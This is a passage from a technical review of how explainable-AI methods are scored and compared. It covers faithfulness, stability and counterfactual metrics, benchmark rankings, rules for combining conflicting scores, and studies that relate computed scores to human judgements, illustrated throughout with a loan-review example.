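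Such scores assume that the model uses what the researcher planted. A network might recognise a T by its crossbar alone, and an explanation that correctly marked only the crossbar could then score lower on precision, though not on importance mass. The network may also use background pixels to correct for brightness or noise, even though those pixels have no relation to the class. Statisticians call these suppressor variables. Clark and colleagues count attributions to suppressor variables as errors because users may misread such attributions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want an explanation to report whatever the model relies on, including spurious clues. The second view seems more useful for loan officers who must decide when to overrule a model, since reliance on a spurious clue is a good reason to overrule it.

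XAI-Units shows that overlap scores can be misleading. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, more than 90% of the attribution for one type of network fell inside the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to about half. The network had learned to use the background, so the explanations with lower scores were probably correct. A tester can catch this problem by changing the planted feature and checking that the output changes too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes this step in a protocol for text. Researchers insert known shortcut words, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and only then check whether an explanation ranks them near the top.

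### Stability and sparsity

Stability scores assume that similar inputs should get similar explanations. An applicant who earns £30,100 should probably see almost the same reasons as one who earns £30,000. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, for all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Lower sensitivity is better, but *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that an explanation that gives every applicant the same numbers scores a perfect zero. Comparing the explanations of very different applicants reveals this flaw. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues do so with contrastivity, which measures how much the explanation changes, relative to the output, when the input is altered so that it gets the opposite decision. A constant explanation also scores zero on contrastivity, where zero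 is the worst score.

Stability tests can also penalise a method for reporting a real jump. The bank's model consists of decision trees, so an extra £100 of income may carry an applicant over a threshold. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues allow for this by dividing by the change in output:

sensitivity = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / (|f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. But many small changes ε leave a tree's output unchanged. The denominator is then just δ, so the score depends heavily on a number the tester picked for convenience.

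Sparsity scores are based on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to use. The simplest version counts the features with a non-zero attribution. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal attributions give 2, Method A's numbers give about 1.8, and a single non-zero attribution gives 1, the best possible score. A method that picked one feature at random would also score 1, so a good sparsity score means little without a test of faithfulness. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' comparison of SHAP versions, the sparser ones tended to do better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes in the input.

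### Scores for counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations have no attributions to rank, so they need other measures. Liedeker and colleagues define the two most common ones for an input x and its changed version x′:

features changed = number of features where xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

proximity = |x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … + |x_d − x′_d|

Lower scores are better for both, on the assumption that people can understand and act on small changes more easily. The refused applicant from the first example could earn £15,000 more or pay off £10,000 of debts. Each option changes one feature, and in thousands of pounds their proximity scores are 15 and 10, so paying off the debts looks easier. But if incomes in the data span £100,000 and debts span £20,000, dividing by those ranges gives 0.15 and 0.50, so earning more looks easier. Neither calculation accounts for what the applicant can actually do.

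A "counterfactual" that changes nothing in the input scores perfectly on both measures, so the team must first check that the model's decision changes. It should also report how often the search succeeds. The method that Liedeker and colleagues used found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 heart patients. An average over only the successes leaves out more than half of the cases, in which a user would have received no explanation.

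A small change can still produce an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Liedeker and colleagues therefore also measure the average distance from x′ to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. A large distance means the suggestion may be unrealistic.

### Scrambling the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation. The researcher replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, in all layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and explains the same input again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. In a second version, the researcher trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with the original model's.

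The best-known failure was guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency maps that produces sharp, convincing outlines of objects. It drew much the same outlines for a scrambled network. Papers differ on how many methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says that only two of those tested passed fully, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists four that passed both versions. The measure of similarity may be one reason for such differences. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures that the original researchers used, including rank correlation, and the 2023 paper notes that some of them registered a clear difference between maps that looked nearly identical.

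The test can also fail a method unfairly. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network may respond mostly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. A method that passes may still be poor, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

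Decision trees have no layers of weights to scramble, so the loan-review team would have to retrain its model on shuffled repayment records. This check is especially valuable for the three candidates that show similar past cases, because the formulas for attributions and counterfactuals don't cover them. If a method finds similar applicants without using the model, it will show the same cases after the shuffle. Such a method doesn't explain the model, though it may still help a loan officer.

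### Testing the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an earlier study in which popular faithfulness scores agreed only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another. On the bird silhouettes, LIME came last of six methods on similarity to the right answer but first on a score for separating important from unimportant areas. It used regions that followed the bird's outline, so it easily separated bird from background, but it often credited the wrong part of the bird.

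Random explanations provide a baseline for interpreting scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used them to check a rank-correlation measure of faithfulness on sets of similarly accurate models. Random attributions scored about 0. On house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME scored 0.71, while on wine quality they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods scored above random on both datasets, but a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset.

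The four-feature loan model shows why this reference point matters. When the test replaces features with zeros, removing them in random order gives an average deletion score of 10.1. Method A scores 7.0, the best possible, and Method B scores 9.5, barely better than random order. When the test instead lowers each feature by one unit, random order averages 20.1. Method B now has the best possible score, 18.5, and Method A scores 20.25, slightly worse than random order.

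## Combining conflicting scores into a ranking or a shortlist

After the automated tests, the loan-review team has a table with one row per candidate method and one column per score. In published benchmarks, the same method rarely leads every column, so the team needs a rule for choosing a single winner or a shortlist. Different rules can lead to different choices.

### Benchmarks in which the scores conflict

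In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explanation methods with 20 computed scores. Eleven of the scores measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 7,560 combinations of method, score, dataset and model. The models classify ordinary images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface).

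Scores for the same property often disagreed. On images, LRP Attention, a method for transformer networks, ranked first on three of the faithfulness scores and 16th or 17th on three others. A team using only two or three scores could have concluded that it was the best method or nearly the worst.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether each method's ranks were closer together than random ranks would be. They usually were for KernelSHAP and two other methods, but for four others, including DeepLIFT, they were significantly closer in only about 27% of cases.

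Scores that agree can also mislead. The three complexity scores ranked the methods almost identically, and all three rated Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps as more complex than most other methods' output. These scores treat every pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one compact blob. Klein and colleagues suspect that people would find the blob simpler.

Many studies rescale their scores and average them, which hides such conflicts. Klein and colleagues instead take the median score for each dataset and model, average those medians, and rank the methods on each score separately. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. On the image faithfulness scores, LRP Attention has a mean rank of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 6.0, while DeepLIFT SHAP has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 3.1. DeepLIFT SHAP therefore ranks better on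 average and is a safer choice. However, ranks discard the distances between scores, so the first and second methods may be far apart or almost level.

The rankings were similar across datasets and models but differed across types of input. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images and the best on point clouds, so a bank with tabular data shouldn't rely on a ranking from an image benchmark.

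### How an average can exaggerate a tiny difference

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods on five faithfulness scores. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Score | Better | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in output during deletion | Higher | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
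| Gap between deleting the least and most important pixels first | Higher | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Similarity to the average explanation across several models | Higher | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| Match with planted patches | Higher | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Each method has the best score in at least one row. Li and colleagues standardise each score by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. They then reverse the sign of infidelity and add the scores to get a single number for each method. Grad-CAM has the highest total, about 1.2.

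Grad-CAM's lead depends on the last row, where all three methods were almost perfect. Standardising makes the 0.002 gap in that row count slightly more than the 0.081 gap in the first row. Without the last row, SmoothGrad would win with about 0.5, and Grad-CAM would get roughly zero. The ranking also changes with the model. Grad-CAM came last of the three on ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network.

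Scores that conflict can still be useful. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty, argues that weakly correlated scores can provide complementary information about the same property. That is plausible, but the team must still decide which information matters for its task.

### Settings, ties and broken scores

Settings other than the choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, measured how well heatmaps matched tumours in brain scans. Their "soft" scores use the size of every attribution. Most of their "hard" scores keep only the top 10% of pixels and treat them equally. The table shows the average standardised scores for two of the four methods they compared.

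| Method | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 1.21 |

Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine pixel detail to Grad-CAM's heatmap, comes out ahead on soft scores but behind on hard ones. The same reversal occurred when the researchers replaced the tumour's full area with its outline, a box around it or a single point inside it.

Other settings affect the ranking much less. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods with 17 scores on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. For two of the faithfulness scores, the order of the methods barely changed whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the features were removed. Several faithfulness scores also agreed well with one another. The order depended more on the property measured. Attention Rollout, which traces attention through a network's layers, came first on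 stability but was among the worst on complexity.

Two of the 17 scores were useless for this comparison. Monotonicity gave nearly every explanation a zero because the slightest noise made an explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost the same result for most methods, although it had correlated fairly well with two other faithfulness scores in M4. A team should therefore check that each score separates the team's own candidate methods before combining it with the others.

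Saifullah and colleagues also tested whether differences in rank were statistically significant, and many were not. Methods whose ranks do not differ significantly are better treated as tied. Even the three methods that did best overall produced different explanations of the same model. On one set of scanned documents, one method indicated that the model relied heavily on the page image, while another indicated that it relied mainly on the text.

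### Compare-xAI's three levels of detail

Belaid and colleagues designed Compare-xAI, their benchmark of simple functional tests, to report results at three levels. Researchers can see a score for each test. Practitioners get five category scores: fidelity, fragility (resistance to manipulation), stability, simplicity and stress (performance on large inputs). Beginners get a single "comprehensibility" score, which is the average of the five category scores and does not involve people reading the explanations. Belaid and colleagues reason that each failed test means extra work for a user who wants to interpret the explanation correctly.

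Half of the methods had an overall score between 0.70 and 0.85, so the score distinguishes few of them. It also hides uneven performance, because the gap between a method's best and worst categories averaged 71.9 percentage points. Two methods with the same overall score could have opposite weaknesses. They may also have been scored on different tests, since the average method was eligible for only about 12 of the 22.

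Averaging by category can also give one test a lot of influence. The paper lists six tests under fidelity but only one under fragility, a manipulation test on which random numbers scored 39 percentage points higher than exact Shapley values. If fragility contains only that test, the test raises the random method's overall score by almost 0.08 relative to exact Shapley values. Half the methods have overall scores within a band about twice that wide.

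The benchmark's website plots overall score against average running time and highlights the Pareto front. A method is on the front if no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The plot shows which methods offer a worthwhile trade-off between score and speed, and the user chooses among them.

### Four rules applied to four methods

Suppose a team has scored four hypothetical methods from 0 to 1 on faithfulness, stability and speed, with higher scores better. The last two columns are weighted averages:

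average = (w₁ × faithfulness + w₂ × stability + w₃ × speed) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Speed | Equal weights | Faithfulness counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In a weighted average, B wins if all scores count equally, and A overtakes it once faithfulness counts more than 2.5 times as much as each of the other scores. Knowing this threshold helps the team, because people who would count faithfulness equally and people who would count it double can still agree on B.

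Rescaling can change the winner too. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use weighted sums to merge several explanations into one, after a common form of rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With faithfulness still counting triple, this puts B ahead of A by 0.62 to 0.60. The speed scores run only from 0.50 to 0.70, so rescaling stretches B's small advantage into the full distance from 0 to 1. Adding a fifth method that nobody would choose can change the winner. If that method scores 0.60, 0.50 and 0, the speed scale starts at 0, B's advantage shrinks, and A wins by 0.74 to 0.62. The team can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example by setting 0 at the score of a random explanation.

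A minimum stability threshold of 0.5 removes A, however faithful it is. This makes sense when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a similar score, which finds the simplest explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness. However, a threshold of 0.5 removes a method that scores 0.49 and keeps one that scores 0.51, even if another run of the test could reverse their order.

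Thresholds also suit measures where improvement stops mattering beyond a certain point. The loan officers need an explanation within two seconds and gain almost nothing from a faster one. If all four methods are fast enough, the team can drop speed from the average, which leaves B and C tied at 0.70.

**Pareto front.** B beats D on all three scores, so D drops out. A, B and C remain because each is best on at least one score. This rule needs no weights, but it removes fewer methods as the number of scores grows. If 12 candidates had completely unrelated scores, about three would remain on average with two scores, between five and six with three, and more than nine with five. Useless methods can also survive. For example, a method whose explanations never change is perfectly stable, so only another perfectly stable method could remove it. Setting a minimum for faithfulness first solves this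 problem.

The same rule can compare individual explanations. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) collects counterfactuals from several methods for each person and discards those that don't change the model's decision or that the person couldn't act on. It then picks one from the Pareto front of those that remain. Every method contributed meaningfully to the front on at least one dataset, so a method with a mediocre average score may produce the best explanation for some people.

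A team can shortlist for variety by keeping the best method of each kind. Suppose A and B are versions of SHAP, C produces counterfactuals and D shows similar past cases. The team then keeps B, C and D, including the one method that is not on the Pareto front. This is reasonable if the scores don't mean the same thing for past cases as for attributions.

Choosing methods of different kinds is only a rough way to get a varied shortlist. In LATEC, methods based on Shapley values performed so differently that Klein and colleagues advise trying several. Karagoz and colleagues grouped methods by their output instead. They measured how scattered each heatmap was and how much of it lay along edges, then chose four of 15 methods to cover the range.

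### Which rule suits which decision

To choose one method for deployment, a team can first use thresholds to remove unacceptable methods, such as any that is no more faithful than random numbers, and then rank the rest by a weighted average of their scores. The weights should reflect the task, and the team should set them before seeing the scores so that nobody can adjust them until a favourite wins. If a small change in the weights changes the winner, the scores aren't enough to choose between the top methods, and the team can decide on cost or ease of maintenance instead.

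For a user study, it makes more sense to apply low thresholds, find the Pareto front within each kind of explanation, and choose a varied set of methods. A weighted average is risky here because the top-ranked methods may all be nearly identical. The loan-review team would compare its feature attributions only with one another, and likewise its counterfactuals and its past cases. The team should drop a candidate only when another beats it by more than the scores vary between runs.

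### What to record

Other people can check the choice only if they know how the team calculated the scores. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for each score. The form covers the property the score is meant to measure, its assumptions, the evidence that it works, its known failures, and how a method could score well without being better. The form also states which property takes priority when scores conflict, and why.

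Their completed example is for the deletion score. They warn that a method could exploit the score by picking features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. If deletion and insertion disagree, they give priority to deletion when users need to know which features the model needs, as in a safety audit. But they treat a high deletion score as good, whereas a low one is better under the usual definition. The form has no field for whether high or low scores are better, so a team should add one.

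It should also include the exact settings. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is a good model. For example, it specifies that infidelity is measured with 50 random changes to each input, with a scale of 0.2 standard deviations.

The cards describe only the scores, so the team needs a second record of how it chose a method. This record should list every candidate with its software version and settings, and give the reason for dropping each one the team rejected. It should also include the weights, thresholds and ends of each scale, along with the date the team fixed them. If the team keeps the full table of scores, a colleague who thinks stability should count for more can recalculate the result. In the four-method example, C ranks above B once stability has more than 1.5 times the weight of each other score.

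## Studies that compare computed scores with human results

The loan-review team can narrow its 12 candidates by computed scores, but it doesn't yet know whether those scores predict which explanations help people. Only a handful of studies have tested this by scoring a set of explanations by computer, showing the same explanations to people, and comparing the results. Most found weak or no agreement between the scores and the human results, and a few found some. Nearly all of them compared explanations that were fairly similar in quality.

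### Correlations across explanations and across methods

The usual summary is a correlation, r, which is 1 if scores and human results rise together perfectly, 0 if there is no consistent trend, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. Researchers can calculate it in several ways, and these can give opposite answers. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which tests automatic scores for machine-written text, defines two of them:

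sample-level correlation = (1/n) × [C(X₁, Y₁) + … + C(Xₙ, Yₙ)]

system-level correlation = C(X̄, Ȳ)

For explanations, Xᵢ lists the computed scores of several methods on input i, Yᵢ lists the human results for the same explanations, and C is the correlation between two lists. The sample-level version computes the correlation across methods for each input, then averages the n correlations. The system-level version averages each method's scores and human results separately over all inputs, then correlates those averages across methods. A team choosing between methods mostly needs the system-level correlation. Many studies of explanations report something else, such as a correlation over the pooled explanations from all methods and inputs, or over different inputs explained by a single method.

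A made-up example with three methods and two images shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Image | Method | Computed score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | B | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | C | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | C | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The pooled correlation over all six rows is 0.79, because image 1 has higher scores and higher ratings than image 2. But on each image the method with the best score has the worst rating, and the sample-level and system-level correlations are both −1. A team that trusted the score because of the pooled correlation would pick method A, which people rated lowest.

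### Judging whether an image classifier is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is an early comparison. The researchers showed 320 lay people images, each with the label an AI had given it and the AI's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people saw only this, while others also saw a heatmap or three similar images from the training data. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals, or from a set of 120 dog breeds. The AI had mislabelled two-thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to cause an error.

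| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the AI | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the AI's confidence in its label. The heatmap in the fourth row came from separate software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without access to the classifier. On ImageNet, this heatmap did about as well as the two real explanation methods, and the similar images did significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dogs, the similar images and Extremal Perturbation both did significantly worse than no explanation.

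Nguyen and colleagues then measured how well Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps for 150 correctly classified images from each dataset matched boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The first score is whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box. The second, intersection over union, is the area that the heatmap and the box share divided by the total area they cover. The third is whether a box drawn around the heatmap's highlighted area has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the three scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

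The correlation may be weak partly because only about two people judged each combination of image and explanation. Suppose the true share of people who judge an image correctly averages 75% across images, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even a perfect computed score would then correlate at only about 0.6 with accuracy measured from two answers, because chance would obscure much of the real difference between images. A correlation of 0.22 is still weak compared with that maximum, but less so than it first appears.

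These correlations also don't cover the largest difference in the ImageNet column, which was between heatmaps and similar images. Overlap with a box can't be calculated for a set of similar images, so a team could not have used that score to decide to try them. The advantage of similar images remained among 11 machine-learning researchers, whose accuracy averaged 76.7% with similar images and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, but the groups of six and five people were too small for firm conclusions.

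### Learning to predict a model's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment on forward simulation, with 1,150 participants. Each person studied five images with the model's predictions, predicted its output for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice more with new examples. Depending on the group, the study images came with one of six feature attributions, with no explanation, or with a control heatmap of the areas that tend to catch the eye, made without the model. The researchers calculated usefulness as a ratio:

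usefulness = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

Each method's score combines the ratios from the three rounds into one number, so 1.34 means roughly 34% more correct predictions than without explanations. Each of the three tasks had about 30 people per group. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves largely by the image backgrounds. In the second, a model separated two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used two species of fox that the model often confused.

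| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Occlusion covers parts of the image and records the change in output, while gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly beat no explanation on huskies and wolves. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves, and no method did on foxes.

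Colin and colleagues compared these results with faithfulness, measured by a deletion test. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. On the first two tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

Some of that failure is unavoidable, because the order of the methods in people's results changed from one task to the next. Saliency maps tied for last among the six methods on huskies and for first on leaves. The rank correlation between the husky and leaf results for the six methods, calculated from the table, is about −0.1. A computed score that ranked the methods in the same order on both tasks could not have matched people's results on both. However, the differences between methods on leaves were small, so chance could have reordered several of them.

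One computed score did track usefulness closely. The researchers used software to estimate how alike the regions that a method highlighted for each class would look to a person. The more alike the regions, the less the heatmaps helped. For example, a heatmap that points to a fox's ear is little help in telling two species apart if their ears look the same to the viewer. Much of this correlation could come from differences between the three tasks rather than between the methods, so the score looks more promising for deciding whether heatmaps suit a task than for choosing among methods. The simplest heatmaps, measured by how well they compressed as image files, also helped most on huskies and wolves, but complexity did not clearly track usefulness on leaves.

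### Ratings, performance and scores for three saliency methods

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) collected ratings, task performance and computed scores for the same three methods. They analysed results from 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom worked with one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three images with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object, and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

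| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of heatmap inside a box around the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

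Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than users of LIME or guided backpropagation, and they made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion, while Grad-CAM led only on insertion and one measure of sparsity. If each score ranked the three methods at random, Grad-CAM would lead on about one in three, so two out of seven is close to chance.

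Some of Grad-CAM's success may be due to how it was displayed. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible copy of the photo, while LIME's display showed the photo faintly and guided backpropagation's left it out. However, every participant also saw the original image above the explanation. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether any of the three methods helped.

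Kares and colleagues also tested whether, within each method, heatmaps with better scores were associated with more accurate estimates. Of the 21 tests, one for each combination of score and method, 12 were statistically significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. Deletion was one of the better scores. A deletion score lower by 0.05 was associated with estimates about 2 points closer to the truth for guided backpropagation and about 1 point closer for LIME. Greater overlap with the object's box was also associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which is consistent with the small positive correlations that Nguyen and colleagues found for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Contrary to expectation, less stable heatmaps were associated with better estimates for two of the methods.

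All 12 results deserve some caution. The scores were averages for each kind of object, so each score had only 12 values per method, however many people took part. The analysis accounted for differences between participants, but not for some objects being easier to judge than others. If people happened to find the classifier's accuracy on ostriches easy to guess, whatever scores the ostrich heatmaps had would look helpful.

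### Heatmap ratings that rose with insertion scores

*Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest match between human ratings and computed scores. Thirty-one people aged 18 to 29 rated heatmaps from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the researchers averaged the ratings, a procedure borrowed from research on television picture quality. The 900 heatmaps came from applying three methods to 300 images that were blurred, noisy, or artificially brightened or darkened. The methods were Grad-CAM and two that detect unusually strong activity in the network's last convolutional layer (FEM) or in all its convolutional layers (MLFEM). After the researchers excluded two people with outlying ratings, the rank correlation between average ratings and insertion scores was 0.61 overall and 0.54 to 0.68 within single methods.

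A correlation that strong over 900 heatmaps is not due to chance, but people may not have been rating the same quality that the insertion test measures. Ratings also correlated positively with deletion scores (0.44 overall). Lower deletion scores are better, and Yu and colleagues do not mention reversing them, so people seem to have preferred heatmaps that did worse on deletion.

The classifier's confidence could explain both results. Insertion and deletion scores are both averages of that confidence, so they tend to be higher for images the classifier recognises easily. People also gave higher ratings when the classifier was right, averaging about 2.9 to 3.2 depending on the method, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 when it was wrong. The made-up example has the same pattern, with one image getting both higher scores and higher ratings. A sample-level correlation would remove the problem because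 it compares the three heatmaps of one image, and the classifier's confidence in the original image is the same for all three. Yu and colleagues have the data to calculate this but report only pooled and single-method correlations.

The instructions may also have strengthened the agreement. Participants learned that a good heatmap should highlight the relevant object when the classifier was right and something else when it was wrong. They were therefore checking whether the heatmap fitted the label, which is closer to testing faithfulness than to testing whether the heatmap helped them do a task.

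### Ratings of counterfactuals

In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Each person rated 12, so each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings. Participants answered five questions about whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

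They compared the ratings with seven computed scores. Three were the number of features changed, the size of the change and the distance to the nearest training data. The other four work as follows:

- Diversity measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the new outcome. If the models give 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72.
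- Completeness is the share of the five largest SHAP attributions, by size, that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.
- The trust score compares distances to the training data:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If the changed mushroom lies 6 units from the nearest poisonous examples and 3 from the nearest edible ones, and the model now calls it edible, the trust score is 2. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure anyone's trust.

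Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The trust score's correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven scores, but the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quality.

The correlations for mushrooms and obesity were stronger than the overall figures and had opposite signs. For mushrooms, measures such as the number and size of changes correlated negatively with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and overall quality (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several of the ratings (0.37 to 0.52). No score had a significant correlation for heart disease. The researchers conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive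 ones for obesity.

The direction of these correlations is in some doubt because the rating scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't say that the researchers reversed it before calculating them. If they did not, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the correlation for diversity had opposite signs for mushrooms and obesity, so a team could not apply a rule about diversity from one dataset to the other.

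Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether several scores together could predict the ratings. Seven scores can form 127 combinations, and the researchers tried them all with five kinds of statistical model. They judged the predictions by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average rating every time. Linear models averaged −1.25, so their squared error was more than twice that of guessing the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still averaged −0.47. The paper describes only one example in detail, predicting satisfaction with heart-disease counterfactuals. The best random forest for that task reached 0.33 with three scores, and adding more scores made the predictions worse.

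The researchers take this decline as a sign that the scores don't complement each other, but it may be due as much to the small sample. The heart-disease data contained 25 counterfactuals, so each model learned from 20 and predicted the other five. With 20 examples, extra scores can easily make predictions worse even if they contain useful information. The figure of 0.33 is probably too optimistic, because it is the best of 127 attempts on such a small sample.

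The small samples also limit what the correlations can show. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Pooling all 85 lowers that threshold to about 0.3, but it also lets positive and negative correlations cancel out. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score good enough to replace human ratings would have shown a large correlation. That is a fair standard for replacing human ratings, but a score with a weaker correlation could still help to discard the worst candidates.

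All 85 counterfactuals came from a single method and changed the model's decision. The study therefore tests whether scores can be used to pick the better explanations from one method, not whether they can be used to rank methods.

### Eight versions of SHAP in risk reviews

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of one explanation method, SHAP. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. In each review, a participant saw the model's risk score and, except in control reviews, a bar chart of the four largest SHAP attributions with short written reasons. The participant then decided whether the case was a risk, reported weak, moderate or strong confidence, and rated any explanation shown as clear or confusing.

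The results are odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for case difficulty and the participant's experience. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from the control. Clarity has no control, so a ratio of 1 represents the average over all versions.

| Values used for hidden features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
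|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Full range of each feature (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real records (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
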